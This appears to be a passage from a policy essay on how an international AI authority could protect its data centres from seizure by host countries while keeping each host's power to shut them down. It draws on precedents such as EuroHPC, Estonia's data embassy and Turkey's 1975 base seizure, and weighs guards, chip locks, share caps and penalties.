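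Host staff already have the passwords to EuroHPC's supercomputers and know how to run them, so a host that wanted to take a whole machine would face almost no technical obstacle. But for the mid-range machines, the host country and its partners already get at least 65 percent of the computing time, because they pay at least that share of the cost. After five years, when the machine's book value reaches zero, EuroHPC transfers its share of the ownership to the host. A host that seized the machine after four years would gain a share that had lost four fifths of its book value and that it would have received for free a year later.

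An AI authority could make the same promise and give its old chips to hosts that had kept the rules. This would give hosts more to lose from a seizure without weakening the veto. However, each host would slowly build up a stock of chips outside the authority's control, and those chips might still be good enough for dangerous work.

The financial penalties in the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's draft contract would hardly deter a government. A host that is late in meeting its obligations owes agreed damages of at most €1 million a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt AI data center at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month, which is about €1 million every four hours. A host that deliberately causes damage has to pay for all of it, but the contract is with the computing center, so it would be less useful against a government that sent police to close the building.

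Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg also covers what happens if the agreement has ended and Luxembourg can't identify Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg must then protect the data as it protects its own archives, and may hand them only to a legal representative of Estonia. An AI authority might face a similar problem if a faction took over its headquarters. Its treaty could require each host to keep its site shut and the machines safe until the members had agreed on who represented the authority. A shutdown would then be lawful in the case for which many members would want a veto.

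### Two hosts that acted anyway

Professor Walden, quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, called the enforceability of diplomatic rules "somewhat doubtful". Much depends on whether the host treats servers as it would a consulate. Estonia wanted its own treaty with Luxembourg partly to avoid being the first to test this in court.

A host can easily set aside a defence agreement, as Turkey did in July 1975. The US Congress had cut off arms sales after Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974. Turkey declared its 1969 agreement with the United States no longer valid, took control of American installations and stopped the intelligence work there. It let the Incirlik air base continue its NATO tasks. Congress eased the embargo that October. In 1978 it agreed to end the embargo, and the installations then resumed work.

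Turkey put pressure on Washington by keeping the American listening equipment idle for about three years, which didn't require being able to run it. The United States also wanted good relations with an ally on the Soviet border, so it is hard to know how much the closures contributed to the end of the embargo. But an authority shouldn't assume that a host in a dispute like this would soon give up, or that the dispute would have anything to do with the machines.

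Kazakhstan, which guards the IAEA's uranium, has used its courts against Russia, which leases the Baikonur spaceport from it until 2050. In March 2023, according to press reports, Kazakh bailiffs impounded property at Baikonur that belonged to a subsidiary of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, over a debt connected with a joint launch-pad project. Russia continued to launch crews from Baikonur that year.

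An international agreement can protect a site from a debt case like this more easily than from a government's decision to close it. The fuel bank agreement protects the IAEA's property from courts and officials, no matter who holds it. An authority would want the same protection for its chips, and should probably own them, since a local company might not share its immunity. But immunity from court seizure would not have helped the United States in 1975, when the Turkish government decided to end its agreement with the United States.

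### Staff and guards

An authority could also make capture harder by recruiting each site's staff from many countries, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed for atomic plants. If most of the people with administrator passwords were foreigners, a host that seized the site would need time to replace them, and some would probably warn the other members.

The veto would survive if each site had both local and foreign staff, because the host's own electricians could still cut the power. Mixed staffing might even strengthen the veto. A host can't tell from a site's power use what a model is learning, so it needs some of its own citizens inside to know when to act. However, the foreign staff could become hostages. The IAEA's fuel bank agreement with Kazakhstan gives the agency's officials immunity from arrest and forbids Kazakhstan to stop them from leaving, but a government that had decided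 to break the treaty could ignore both rules.

Guards from other member states might stop a faction with a few dozen armed men. Against an army, they would only need to delay it until someone gave the command to erase the keys.

The guards' location would therefore matter a lot. Guards around the server rooms would give the staff time to erase the keys, but the host could still cut the power at the substation. Extending the guard to the substation and an on-site power plant would also protect the authority from the host's veto.

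### Remote disabling, spare machines and a cap

If the machines need regular permission from abroad to keep running, the host gains less by seizing them. But other members could then threaten the host by withholding permission. For example, four founders with this power could stop the machines in New Zealand until it changed its fishing policy. A host might reasonably accept this arrangement only if members had to refuse permission for every site at once, so that they would share the loss.

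Spare machines would protect the authority from threats. In a 10-gigawatt network, a small host has 625 megawatts. At the Wall Street Journal's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, replacing that capacity in advance would cost

0.625 × $50 billion ≈ $31 billion

The authority would have to spend $250 billion to be ready to lose the American half. It could use the spare machines for work it was willing to suspend, so the money would not be entirely wasted. But the spare machines that let the authority ignore a host seeking a better trade deal would also let it ignore one that had discovered something alarming.

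A cap on each host's share would deal with the largest host more directly. In the invented example, a host gives up 21.1 points by seizing its site, so it gains nothing if it has less than 21.1 percent of the machines. A cap of 20 percent would therefore remove the United States' incentive to seize its site, even if it was certain to succeed.

Capping each host's share at 20 percent would also remove the American veto over the training run that needs 80 percent of the compute, since exactly enough would remain if the American sites shut down. The exact match is a coincidence, but any cap involves the same kind of choice between limiting a host's leverage and preserving its veto. Because the machines would go to other countries, two hosts with 20 percent each could stop the run together, but neither could do it alone to win a private dispute.

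A cap would be hard to negotiate, since Forethought offered the United States half of the compute mainly to persuade it to join.

### What each measure does to the veto

Measures that protect a whole site tend to weaken the host's veto as well as make capture harder, while protecting only the chips and models can leave the host free to shut them down.

| Measure | Seizing the machines to use them | Threatening a shutdown | The host's physical veto |
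|---|---|---|---|
| Inviolability and guaranteed power | Illegal, but still possible | Illegal, but still possible | Weaker, because a justified shutdown is illegal too |
| Guards around the whole site | Harder for a faction; a short delay for an army | Harder | Weaker |
| On-site power | Little effect | Weaker threat | Weaker |
| Spare capacity elsewhere | Others can respond better | Weaker threat | Weaker |
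| Cap on each host's share | Less to gain | Weaker threat from the largest host | Weaker for the largest host, stronger for others |
| Mixed staff | Harder for some weeks | Little effect | Intact, and better informed |
| Guards around the server rooms only | Time to erase keys | No effect | Intact |
| Locked chips and encrypted models | Much harder while the locks hold | No effect | Intact |
| Permission from abroad that expires | Chips soon stop | No effect | Intact; members abroad gain a veto too |

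Of the measures that leave the veto intact, locked chips and encrypted models do the most to prevent capture. Suppose the United States had a 60 percent chance of getting unlocked chips to work. By seizing them, it could expect to gain 30 points and lose 21.1. If locks cut its chance to 20 percent, its expected gain would fall to 10 points, and it would do better to leave the site alone.

The treaty could support the locks by giving each host the right to shut down the site but not to enter it. The main circuit breakers and the fuel valves for the backup generators would be in a separate building outside the fence, which the host's engineers could enter at any time. A host that feared the AI would then not need to send soldiers into the server rooms. If it sent them anyway, the other members would know it probably wanted the machines, and could erase the keys and impose sanctions at once.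 Under the present kind of inviolability clause, a host that broke in could claim it was only trying to switch something off.

The host would also need a way to check that the switches outside the fence controlled everything inside. It could test them once a year, during planned maintenance.

### Making blackmail expensive

None of these locks or fences would stop a host from using the switches outside the site to blackmail the other members. The other members could only change the consequences the host would face for a shutdown and how much the shutdown would hurt them.

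One option is to let any host stop its site lawfully for a limited time, such as 30 days, without having to prove its case. To continue for longer, it would need the support of, say, two other hosts, or would have to pay a penalty that grew every week. In the invented example, a small host's site does work worth 6.25 points a year, so a 30-day stop would cost the members

6.25 × 30 / 365 ≈ 0.5 points

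and a 30-day stop by the United States would cost about 4 points. Neither is a large sum to hold over the others, but a month might be long enough to examine a suspicious model.

The treaty's deadline would not physically restore power, so a government that believed the model could cause a catastrophe would keep the power off and accept the penalty. A government using the veto to seek a lower tariff would probably turn the power back on if the penalty was larger than the benefit it hoped to win.

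Much would depend on who decided whether to waive the penalty. If the authority decided, a host would need approval from the body it was trying to restrain. The other hosts would be better judges, though they might side with the authority because a shutdown interrupts their own services. They would also struggle to collect a penalty from the United States if it hosted half of the machines, since it could respond to each new fine by keeping its sites offline for another month.
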